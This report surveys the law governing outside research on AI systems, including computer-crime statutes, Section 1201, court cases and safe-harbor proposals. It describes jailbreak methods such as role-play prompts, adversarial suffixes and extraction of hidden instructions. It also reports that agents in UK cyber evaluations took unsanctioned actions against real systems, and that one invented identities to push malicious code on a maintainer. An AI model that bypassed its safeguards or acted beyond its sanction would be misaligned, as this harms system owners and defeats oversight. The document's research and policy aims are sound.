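# Legitimate research on AI systems: evaluation, red-teaming, interoperability testing and local experimentation, and the conditions they must meet

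## The kinds of research and the rules that bear on them

People outside AI companies study AI systems by measuring how well the systems perform, attacking them to find flaws, connecting them to other software and running copies on their own computers. University researchers, journalists, artists, security professionals, government institutes and hobbyists all do this work. No single statute governs it in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Testers are instead subject to computer-crime law, copyright, data protection law, contracts and the rules of the company that made the system. Which of these apply depends on where the model runs and what the tester does to it.

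Companies also test their own systems. The usual argument for outside testing is that without it, companies "grade their own homework", as *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts it. Outside evaluation also brings in thousands of extra testers and people from places and backgrounds that developers lack, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Some results support these arguments. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that researchers found in systems already on the market, including safeguards that failed in languages with little digital text and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own customization service.

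Companies still have reasons to restrict testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A malicious evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to help with a cyberattack. Someone who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can work out trade secrets such as its size. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a test can expose users' private data. These reasons do not all justify the same restrictions. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold a model's internals, but a poor reason to forbid awkward questions to a public chatbot. Preventing misuse is a better reason to forbid them, because a company that sees only the prompts cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same words.

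### Four activities

Evaluation means using a stated procedure to measure what an AI system does, or how well or safely it does it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for tests of safety, capability and risk, while *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses it for every empirical test of how a model behaves on a given input. The broader sense suits a discussion of rules better, because a ban on automated queries applies to a spelling test as much as to a test of dangerous knowledge.

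A pilot study by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is an ordinary example. One of the applications it tested was a meal planner. NIST gave the planner a fixed list of requests, such as Fourth of July hamburgers for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for a celiac patient, and annotators assessed the answers.

Red-teaming is evaluation that deliberately tries to make a system fail or produce what its developer forbids. In the same pilot, human red-teamers tried to make the meal planner suggest recipes with ingredients the user could not eat. NIST also ran field tests in which people simply planned a meal. On a ten-point risk scale, one application scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts, 3.39 with the red-teamers and 2.80 with the ordinary users. A single application proves little, but in this case the risk score varied considerably with the method, and red-teaming did not produce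 the highest score.

CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, treats red-teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation, as do Longpre and colleagues. Usage is looser in practice. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop at the Georgetown University research center, reports that people often use the word interchangeably with capability testing, and that some practitioners think it need not involve an attack. It also warns that red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none.

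The term "red team" also causes legal confusion. In cybersecurity, where it originated, a red team works with the target's permission and under agreed rules of engagement. AI researchers also use the term for people who may have no permission from anyone. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team would normally settle scope and consent. Readers therefore can't tell from "we red-teamed the model" whether the testers had authorization, meaning permission from the person entitled to give it.

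Interoperability testing means examining a system to make other software or data work with it. For example, the developer of a screen reader for blind users might send a chatbot's programming interface a few dozen harmless requests to learn how it formats tables and error messages, so that the screen reader can speak them aloud. It does not matter for this purpose whether the answers are true or safe.

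Local experimentation means running, probing or modifying a model on hardware the researcher controls. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, comes in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and anyone can download it under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. A linguist might train the smaller one further on texts in a minority language and compare its translations before and after, all on an offline computer.

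These categories overlap, partly because evaluation, red-teaming and interoperability testing are defined by their purpose, while local experimentation is defined by where it takes place. The linguist who compares translations is also evaluating the model, and would be red-teaming it if the aim were to break its refusals. Work can also change category quickly. If one of the screen-reader developer's malformed requests returns another customer's data, the developer has unintentionally moved into security research, which carries different duties.

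### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an account or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and run the model under a license. This difference determines most of what a researcher can learn and many of the permissions they need.

A researcher using a typical hosted model sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Hidden instructions from the provider, content filters, web search and more than one model may sit between the two. Michaelov and colleagues call the result a credit assignment problem. A tester who gets a refusal, for example, cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. Providers also change the product over time. On a test of whether a number is prime, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by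 up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Researchers can vary the prompts and perhaps a few settings. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it a little more on their own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example.

An open-weight model gives the researcher a fixed copy. The researcher can read the probability of every possible next word, inspect the model's internal activity, alter the weights and restore the original. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts privacy among the main benefits, since sensitive data can stay on site. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Developers often withhold the training data and training code, and some licenses, including Meta's Llama licenses,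 restrict use. Downloading also has a drawback for everyone else because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a developer cannot repair a flaw in copies that others already hold.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: black-box (questions and answers only), grey-box (some internals, such as output probabilities) and white-box (all internals, and the ability to fine-tune). A company can give a chosen evaluator grey-box or white-box access to a hosted model without handing over the weights.

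Whether a hosted model is adequate for research depends on the claim being tested. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that hosted models are good enough for an existence proof, which shows that a behavior can occur, but good enough only in principle for comparing models, and no use for studying internal mechanisms. A successful red-team attack is an existence proof, so it is valid even if the tester knows nothing about how the model works internally. A claim that one company's model is safer than another's needs much more evidence, which outsiders can seldom supply for hosted models.

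### The layers of rules

A researcher in the United States might open a personal ChatGPT account and write a harmless role-play scene to see whether the model will stop following one of its safety rules. The researcher plans to publish the result. Several sets of rules apply to this test at once, and different people enforce them.

Company usage policies are the rules most likely to restrict researchers. A usage policy lists forbidden uses, and the company enforces it alone, usually by closing the account. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the company's guardrails without prior authorization, including by jailbreaking (manipulating a model into ignoring its restrictions). Penalties range from a warning to slower or limited service to termination. The policy's exception for security research covers people who use Claude, Anthropic's model, to test computer systems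 that they own or have permission to test, but it does not cover attacks on Claude.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted about 42,000 of them. These totals cover every sort of violation, so they do not show how many researchers lost access. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist whose tests of the image generator Midjourney pointed to a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions, without refunds, soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

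The researcher is also bound by contract. By opening the account, the researcher accepted OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The role-play prompt probably breaches these terms, whatever the motive. An innocent evaluation might breach them too, because they also forbid automated extraction of outputs, and a script that sends a thousand arithmetic questions to a consumer account does that. (Business terms govern the programming interface, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have their own terms.) OpenAI can enforce the contract by claiming damages or seeking an order to stop. It sends most disputes to private arbitration but reserves the right to seek a court order against unauthorized use. If a single role-play prompt caused the company no loss, it would have little to claim in damages.

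Some civil statutes let a company sue even without a breach of contract. In the United States the main ones are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. How they apply to a cleverly worded prompt is uncertain. Longpre and colleagues recount that when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In Europe, data-protection authorities can also fine a tester who mishandles personal data.

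The heaviest penalties are criminal fines and prison, and normally only public authorities can seek them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is both a criminal and a civil statute, and the UK has a similar criminal law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Criminal law can also apply to a model's output, since in some places it is an offense to knowingly generate certain images for any purpose. A company's promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but Congress has not made that policy law.

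Research ethics is separate from all of this. A university ethics board can refuse or halt a study, a funder can withdraw money, and a journal can decline or retract the paper, all without showing that the researcher broke a law. An ethics board would probably have few questions about the role-play test, but it would have many if the researcher tried the scene on unsuspecting members of the public.

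If the researcher runs the same test on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, there is no account involved and the terms of service no longer apply, but the license, criminal law and ethics still do.

### Lawful, protected and entitled

People arguing about this research often treat three separate claims as one: that the work is lawful, that the researcher is protected, and that the researcher is entitled to access.

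Research is lawful when it breaks no statute. Breaching a contract is a private wrong, but computer-misuse law determines whether the breach can also turn ordinary use into unlawful access. Research is protected when those who could retaliate have promised not to, or when the law stops them. A legal safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from account suspension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rightly argues for both together, since a researcher who isn't sued can still lose the account the work depends on. When Stanford HAI published its brief in February 2025, no major developer offered full protection.

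The rarest position for a researcher is to be entitled to access, which means somebody else has a duty to provide it. The clearest new example comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that on August 31, 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules, which no AI chatbot had faced before. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that from January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI for work on systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. The right to data also doesn't include permission to attack the model,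 so an approved researcher who wants to jailbreak ChatGPT will still need OpenAI's permission.

The linguist with a downloaded model is in the easiest position because there is a license to rely on and no account to lose. The role-play tester may well be acting lawfully, but has no evident protection and no right to continue if OpenAI closes the account. Each activity typically needs the following permissions.

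| Activity | On a hosted model | On an open-weight model | On either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | An account, and terms that allow the method, especially automated querying | A license that covers the use | Consent and ethics review where people take part; a legal basis for handling personal data |
| Red-teaming | The company's prior authorization to bypass safeguards, or a safe harbor that covers it | A license that does not forbid it | Legal authority for any output that is a crime to produce, which a company cannot give |
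| Interoperability testing | An account; permission or a legal exception for reverse engineering; authorization to train another model on the outputs | A license that covers the combined software, including any redistribution | Permission from the owner of any other system that the test connects to |
| Local experimentation | Not possible, because the provider keeps the weights | A license to run and modify the model | Permission from the owner of the hardware, if that is someone else |

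## Authorization: when testing a hosted model is unlawful access

A researcher who uses prompts to bypass a hosted model's safety rules has probably broken a contract. Whether the researcher has also committed a computer crime depends on whether the access was authorized. In the United States, the main law on this question is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 out of concern about intrusions into government and bank computers, but it now covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including the servers behind ChatGPT and Claude.

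### What the American statute forbids

The act's broadest offense is to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Someone who guesses a stranger's password has no authorization at all. Someone who exceeds authorized access is allowed to access the computer, but uses that access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". A first offense usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for instance, the offender acted for financial gain. A company can also sue, but usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The act also punishes intentional damage, so a tester who deliberately crashes a service can be guilty even with a valid account.

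Courts disagreed for years about the word "entitled". Some convicted people who were free to look at the information but used it for a purpose their employer had forbidden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He used his own credentials, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the act, because the database was open to him whatever his motive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off limits, "such as files, folders, or databases". The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either can or can't enter an area.

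In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. This matters to AI researchers because, if a contract is enough, a company could try to make testing its safeguards a crime by stating in its terms of service that anyone who does so has no permission to access the system.

A federal trial court in Washington had already rejected that idea in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Two computer scientists, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to test whether job websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers and compare how the sites ranked them, which the sites' terms forbade. Judge John Bates concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms does not violate the access provision. He reasoned that few users read such terms, companies can change them at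 will, and a criminal law that incorporated them would let website owners define crimes. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer needed protection from the statute. The decision is closely relevant to AI evaluation because fake personas are also a common way to test a chatbot for bias. However, other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

A researcher who opens a second account after an explicit ban takes a greater legal risk than one who only breaks the usage policy on a first account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking the terms was not enough for liability, but that continuing after the letter was access without authorization. Several large AI companies have their headquarters in that court's territory.

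### Whether a prompt can be a break-in

Suppose the role-play scene gets the model to answer a question it would normally refuse. To convict the researcher of exceeding authorized access, a prosecutor would have to show that the provider's server is a protected computer, that the researcher accessed it intentionally, and that the researcher obtained information from a part of it that was off limits to them. Nobody would seriously contest the first two points, and the model's reply probably counts as information. The hard part would be identifying the off-limits area that the reply came from.

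A researcher who uses a role-play prompt to get around a hosted model's refusals doesn't ordinarily seem to bypass an access barrier. The account allows the researcher to send prompts, and this one reaches the model the same way as a request for a recipe. The model generates its answer rather than retrieving it from a file closed to other customers. Most usage policies also restrict what customers do with the model, rather than which parts of the system they may enter. In Van Buren v. United States, a police department had similarly restricted an officer's use of a database, and the Supreme Court held that violating the restriction didn't make his search a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

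A provider could reply that a safeguard is more than a contract term, because the provider's engineers built it to stop certain outputs and the researcher knowingly worked to defeat it. That looks somewhat like picking a lock. The comparison is weak when the safeguard only limits what the model writes, but much stronger when it protects stored information. A chatbot may hold hidden instructions from its developer, or be able to search company files or other customers' conversations. If a prompt makes the chatbot retrieve any of these, the researcher has obtained existing information from a place that was meant to be closed, which is close to what the Supreme Court described.

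Text that a model has memorized from its training data is harder to classify. It existed before the prompt, but it is not stored in a separate folder. The model's weights encode it along with everything else the model learned, and the provider uses the same weights to answer every customer.

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney and colleagues examined several attacks, including stealing a model by querying it and working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They found that some attacks could be unlawful in one part of the United States and lawful in another because courts read the CFAA differently. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the act narrowly in *Van Buren*. The ruling removed much of the disagreement about forbidden purposes, but it did not explain what counts as a gate inside a language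 model. Kumar, Albert and Penney took up that question in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) and found the answer still unclear.

The best-known accusation of hacking by prompt is OpenAI's against The New York Times. The Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, attaching examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that producing the examples took tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI's motion did not include a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and used the allegation mainly to support the argument that ordinary customers do not use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles. In April 2025, Judge Sidney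 Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead and dismissed some of the others, without deciding whether the prompts amounted to hacking. The episode shows that a company may describe adversarial testing as hacking when the results embarrass it, but it is little evidence of whether a court would agree.

Testers increasingly use AI agents to send prompts, which raises the question of who is accessing the computer. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, reports the first appellate ruling on this question. Amazon had obtained an injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can use websites on a person's behalf. On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states vacated the injunction. It reasoned that the agent is "a tool, not a person", so when a user directs it to a site, the user is accessing the site.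 The court limited its ruling to the federal act and its Californian counterpart, and Amazon can still pursue its contract and tort claims.

Under the ruling, using an agent to run an evaluation doesn't change whether a researcher's access is authorized. The ruling is less helpful when an agent accesses systems its operator never sent it to. *Policy Pulse* also reports that in July 2026, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. The American offense requires intentional access, so an operator who had no idea this would happen has a good defense, but the defense is weaker if the operator had seen it happen in earlier runs and carried on.

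### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201, the copyright provision on digital locks, sets a separate standard. It protects a measure only if the measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, meaning that it ordinarily requires a person to apply some information or process, such as a password, with the copyright owner's authority to reach the work. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing, disabling or impairing the measure, without that authority. Hosted AI systems contain software that copyright probably protects, so a tester who circumvented a measure controlling access to that software could be liable even if the test itself infringed no copyright.

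Section 1201 has permanent exceptions, including one for reverse engineering to make programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that Section 1201 itself is preventing a lawful use, or is likely to in the next three years.

In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne, OpenPolicy and a group of academics joined in and widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which included discrimination and other harmful outputs. Several of the academics had also worked on the safe-harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but the supporters feared that it did not cover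 testing whether a chatbot can be made to discriminate, since racial bias is not obviously a security flaw. In a later letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that researchers had met real technical barriers and that the lack of an exemption was harming their work.

The objections came mostly from groups with other digital locks to protect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records opposition from ACT, a trade association for app developers, from the licensors of copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and from a coalition of entertainment trade groups. The disc licensors pointed out that televisions and disc players now contain AI, so a loosely worded exemption might let people break the protection on films. The opponents also argued that the researchers' actual problem was terms of service. The entertainment coalition's representative said at the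 hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She narrowed the request to generative AI systems offered as online services, because the supporters had shown no comparable difficulty with downloaded models. Even for these services, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the obstacle to research is the platforms' control over their own systems. A company can close an account, withdraw an old model or hide a model's output probabilities whether or not Section 1201 exists, so an exemption would not help researchers.

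The Office also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. It considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, and breaking into one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's. Most trial courts have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even when the user has no right to use it.
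- **Rate limits.** These stop a customer from sending too many requests too quickly. They require customers to hold back, and no key or code opens them. A script that waits and tries again is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
- **Guardrails.** Companies filter inputs and outputs, add hidden instructions to a customer's prompt, and train models to refuse. None of these requires a customer to supply a key, and a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

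The reasoning on guardrails is persuasive for role-play, but less so for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of seemingly random text that researchers add to a prompt to make a model comply. The Office conceded that these were the closest thing in the record to traditional circumvention, though it still doubted that they qualified. It took a similar view of fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals. Researchers had found that fine-tuning can do this even by accident, which suggests that the model's training was never a strong barrier.

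The supporters' evidence of harm did not convince the Office either. One research team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking study, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension, but the team did not say that it feared a copyright claim. The artist whom Midjourney suspended had opened two more accounts and finished the project. OpenAI's "hacking" allegation had no clear link to Section 1201. The Office wanted a concrete example of research that the statute had stopped, though it did not require a threatened lawsuit. That standard is hard to meet because researchers seldom publish accounts of studies they decided not to do. But the record also contained many jailbreaking studies that researchers had completed on commercial chatbots without apparent trouble.

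The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. But in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), it doubted that several of the barriers fell under Section 1201 and asked the Office to say so explicitly if it agreed. Unlike the Office, NTIA thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions does circumvent a technical measure, because the developer trained the model not to reveal them. I expect a court would find this jailbreak the hardest to excuse, since the hidden instructions are an existing text that the developer tried to keep secret.

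NTIA also proposed dropping the usual condition that researchers work on lawfully acquired devices or with the system owner's permission. Without that change, an exemption would have been useless to people testing a chatbot against the company's wishes. The U.S. Copyright Office called the change a "dramatic expansion" and worried about abuse and about who would pay for the computing. It also declined NTIA's fallback suggestion to interpret the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research.

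### A clarification without protection

The Library of Congress (2024) followed the Register's advice to refuse the petition in a rule that took effect on October 28, 2024. Supporters of the petition still called the outcome a partial success, in HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Center calls the reasons for the refusal good news because the Copyright Office had explained that jailbreak prompts and replacement accounts do not by themselves violate Section 1201.

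This helps a researcher who receives a threatening letter, but it is much weaker than an exemption, which is a regulation that a defendant can rely on in court. The Office only explained why it refused to issue one, and a judge can disagree with that explanation. The Office also called a violation only "unlikely" on the record before it, and that record predates most of today's AI agents. In a footnote, the Office says it does not approve of opening accounts to evade a ban. Conduct that doesn't violate Section 1201 can still risk liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as *Power Ventures* shows.

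Still, an exemption would not have solved the problem, because it would have covered only Section 1201 and left contract and computer-crime law as they were. It would also have covered only the act of circumvention. Other parts of Section 1201 ban supplying tools for circumvention, and NTIA warns that an exemption can be worth little to people who need someone else's help to use it. Refusing the exemption also had a modest advantage. The Office feared that granting it would imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law, when they probably were not.

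The U.S. Copyright Office invited researchers to try again with better evidence, and the next round has begun. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out the timetable. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

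*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of the ten exemption classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of these covers AI research, but that does not quite rule out an AI class among the other four. If there isn't one, researchers will probably have to wait for the next round, since the petition deadline has passed and exemptions from this round run until October 2030.

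The Office intends to renew the security research exemption, as the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin had asked. The exemption's conditions make it more useful for examining AI software on one's own device than for probing a company's servers without permission. Gayed also reports that the Office intends to renew the exemptions for text and data mining, and that it confirmed qualifying researchers may break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. This helps researchers who build models but gives no new rights to people who test models belonging to others.

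### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways stricter than the American statute. Its basic offense is making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person who controls it has not consented to access of that kind. The offense requires no damage or dishonest motive, and the maximum sentence is two years.

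In 1999 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, applied this to an American Express employee who had permission to open the customer accounts assigned to her. It held that her access to other customers' accounts was unauthorized, even though she reached them through the same system. An American court would probably reach the same result under *Van Buren* if those accounts were off limits to her. But Britain has no equivalent of *Sandvig*, and a company's terms could matter more there because the act depends on consent. A researcher who has read a clause forbidding jailbreaks may find it hard to deny knowing that the company objected.

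The British act has no defense for research in the public interest, and security professionals have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. His statement does not protect anyone from prosecution. The wording of any defense will also matter for AI, because a model's tendency to give women worse career advice may not count as a vulnerability, whereas a flaw that exposes customers' data plainly does.

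A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access without right when the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble states that breaking terms of service should not be enough by itself for criminal liability, which is close to the result in *Sandvig*. A preamble guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, and each country writes its own offense, which may go beyond the directive's minimum.

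Portugal has gone further and protects researchers in its criminal law. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026, added an article on cybersecurity research to its cybercrime law. The article exempts acts that would otherwise count as illegal access or interception, even without the system owner's permission, if the researcher is only trying to find vulnerabilities and improve security by reporting them. The researcher may not seek payment beyond ordinary professional earnings and must do no more than the purpose requires. The exemption does not cover disrupting a service, altering data, phishing or installing malware. The researcher must also report the flaw promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, keep any data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the repair.

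Latvia proposed something similar in July 2026, but *Policy Pulse* points out two weaknesses in the draft. Protection would depend partly on whether the test overburdened or endangered the system, which even a careful researcher cannot fully control. The draft would leave the criminal code unchanged and rely on an explanatory note that does not bind prosecutors or courts. It would also cover only systems that belong to essential services and other regulated organizations, which would exclude many chatbots. Public consultation closed on August 28.

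### Another customer's data

A researcher pays for an account with a chatbot that stores customers' conversations and can search them. While testing whether a role-play scene makes the chatbot ignore its instructions, the researcher receives a paragraph from a stranger's conversation, including a name and home address.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, retrieving a stranger's stored conversation is far more serious than getting the model to swear, because the conversation is off limits to the researcher. The offense requires intent, and the researcher did not set out to reach the conversation, so a prosecution over the single paragraph the model returned would be weak. It would be stronger if the researcher, now knowing what the prompt does, sent it again to look for other users' conversations. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research might discourage a federal charge,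 but it would not stop a civil suit. The company could probably count the cost of investigating the leak toward the $5,000 loss threshold.

The researcher might argue that the gate was up, since the chatbot gave the data to anyone who asked in the right way. An older case shows the risk of relying on this argument. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and an associate found that an AT&T server would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right device number. They used a script to collect about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014, after he had served about a year, an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court noted that there was no evidence that anyone had breached a password gate, but it did not decide whether the access was unlawful.

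The source of the paragraph also matters. If the model memorized it in training, the prompt did not open anyone's stored conversation, and the argument for unlawful access is much weaker. The researcher usually can't tell from the output whether the text came from training or from a stored conversation. Repeating the prompt many times might settle the question, but it is also the conduct most likely to look like deliberate collection. The safer course is to stop, report the prompt and let the company check its own logs.

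Section 1201 adds little. The stranger's messages might be copyrighted, but under the Copyright Office's reasoning, sending a prompt from a valid account is not circumvention. NTIA's view of hidden instructions could lead to a different answer, since the developer presumably designed the chatbot to keep customers' conversations separate. Either way, the contract probably allows the company to close the account.

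In the UK, the researcher could truthfully say that the first disclosure was unintended. A second attempt would look much like the American Express case, and an intention to warn the company would not be a defense. In Portugal, the researcher could claim the statutory exemption after the first disclosure by reporting it promptly and protecting the data. Sending the prompt once more to confirm the flaw might count as necessary, but harvesting a thousand conversations would not. Latvia's draft is stricter. Its explanatory note forbids researchers to use a vulnerability to verify its impact, so the researcher could lose protection by deliberately repeating the prompt even once.

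## Good faith: what safe harbors protect and who decides

Portugal protects some security researchers by statute. In most other places, researchers depend on promises from prosecutors and companies, and nearly all of these promises require good faith. The usual definition comes from the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy for US federal prosecutors dated May 19, 2022. The department took the definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights about Section 1201. Under the policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research.

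### The Justice Department's definition

The definition covers the researcher's purpose, the manner of the test and the use of the results. The researcher must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a "security flaw or vulnerability". This excludes a competitor looking for trade secrets. It probably doesn't exclude a tester who hopes for a reward or a publication, since that person still accesses the computer to test it.

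The word "security" causes more trouble for AI research because, as in the Section 1201 debate, it may leave out tests for bias. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, made the same point in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026). She said the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI.

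The researcher must carry out the test in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. A careful test can still qualify if it goes wrong. Overloading a live service would fail this requirement even if nobody were hurt, as would copying thousands of customer records when one would prove the point.

Finally, the researcher must use the results "primarily" to make that class of machines or services, or their users, safer. "Primarily" means the researcher may also earn a fee or publish a paper. The condition excludes selling the flaw to criminals, as well as extortion, which the policy gives as an example of bad faith. Because the benefit can go to a whole class of services, a researcher could publish a jailbreak so that other chatbot companies can check for it, even if the company whose chatbot was tested does nothing.

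The policy also helps some people whose work falls outside this definition. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, but the Department of Justice lets its prosecutors charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas. A role-play prompt that merely breaks a chatbot's usage policy should therefore not lead to such a federal charge, whatever the user's purpose.

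Other parts are less favorable to researchers. A technical barrier counts even if it fails, so a researcher who extracts a stranger's conversation can't safely argue that the access was allowed because the chatbot output it. Once a person has received and understood a clear written order to stop, the department treats any further access as unauthorized, much as the court did in *Power Ventures*.

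The policy is guidance for prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. The Department of Justice can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a "good start" that does not "go far enough". The department said in its announcement that the policy does require prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges, and to inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against that section's advice.

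### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make similar promises. Their proposal went beyond security to cover good-faith research on any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally forbids users to elicit. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

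Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and it would hear appeals and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might hurt the company. The authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists rate limits among the obstacles this safe harbor should address.

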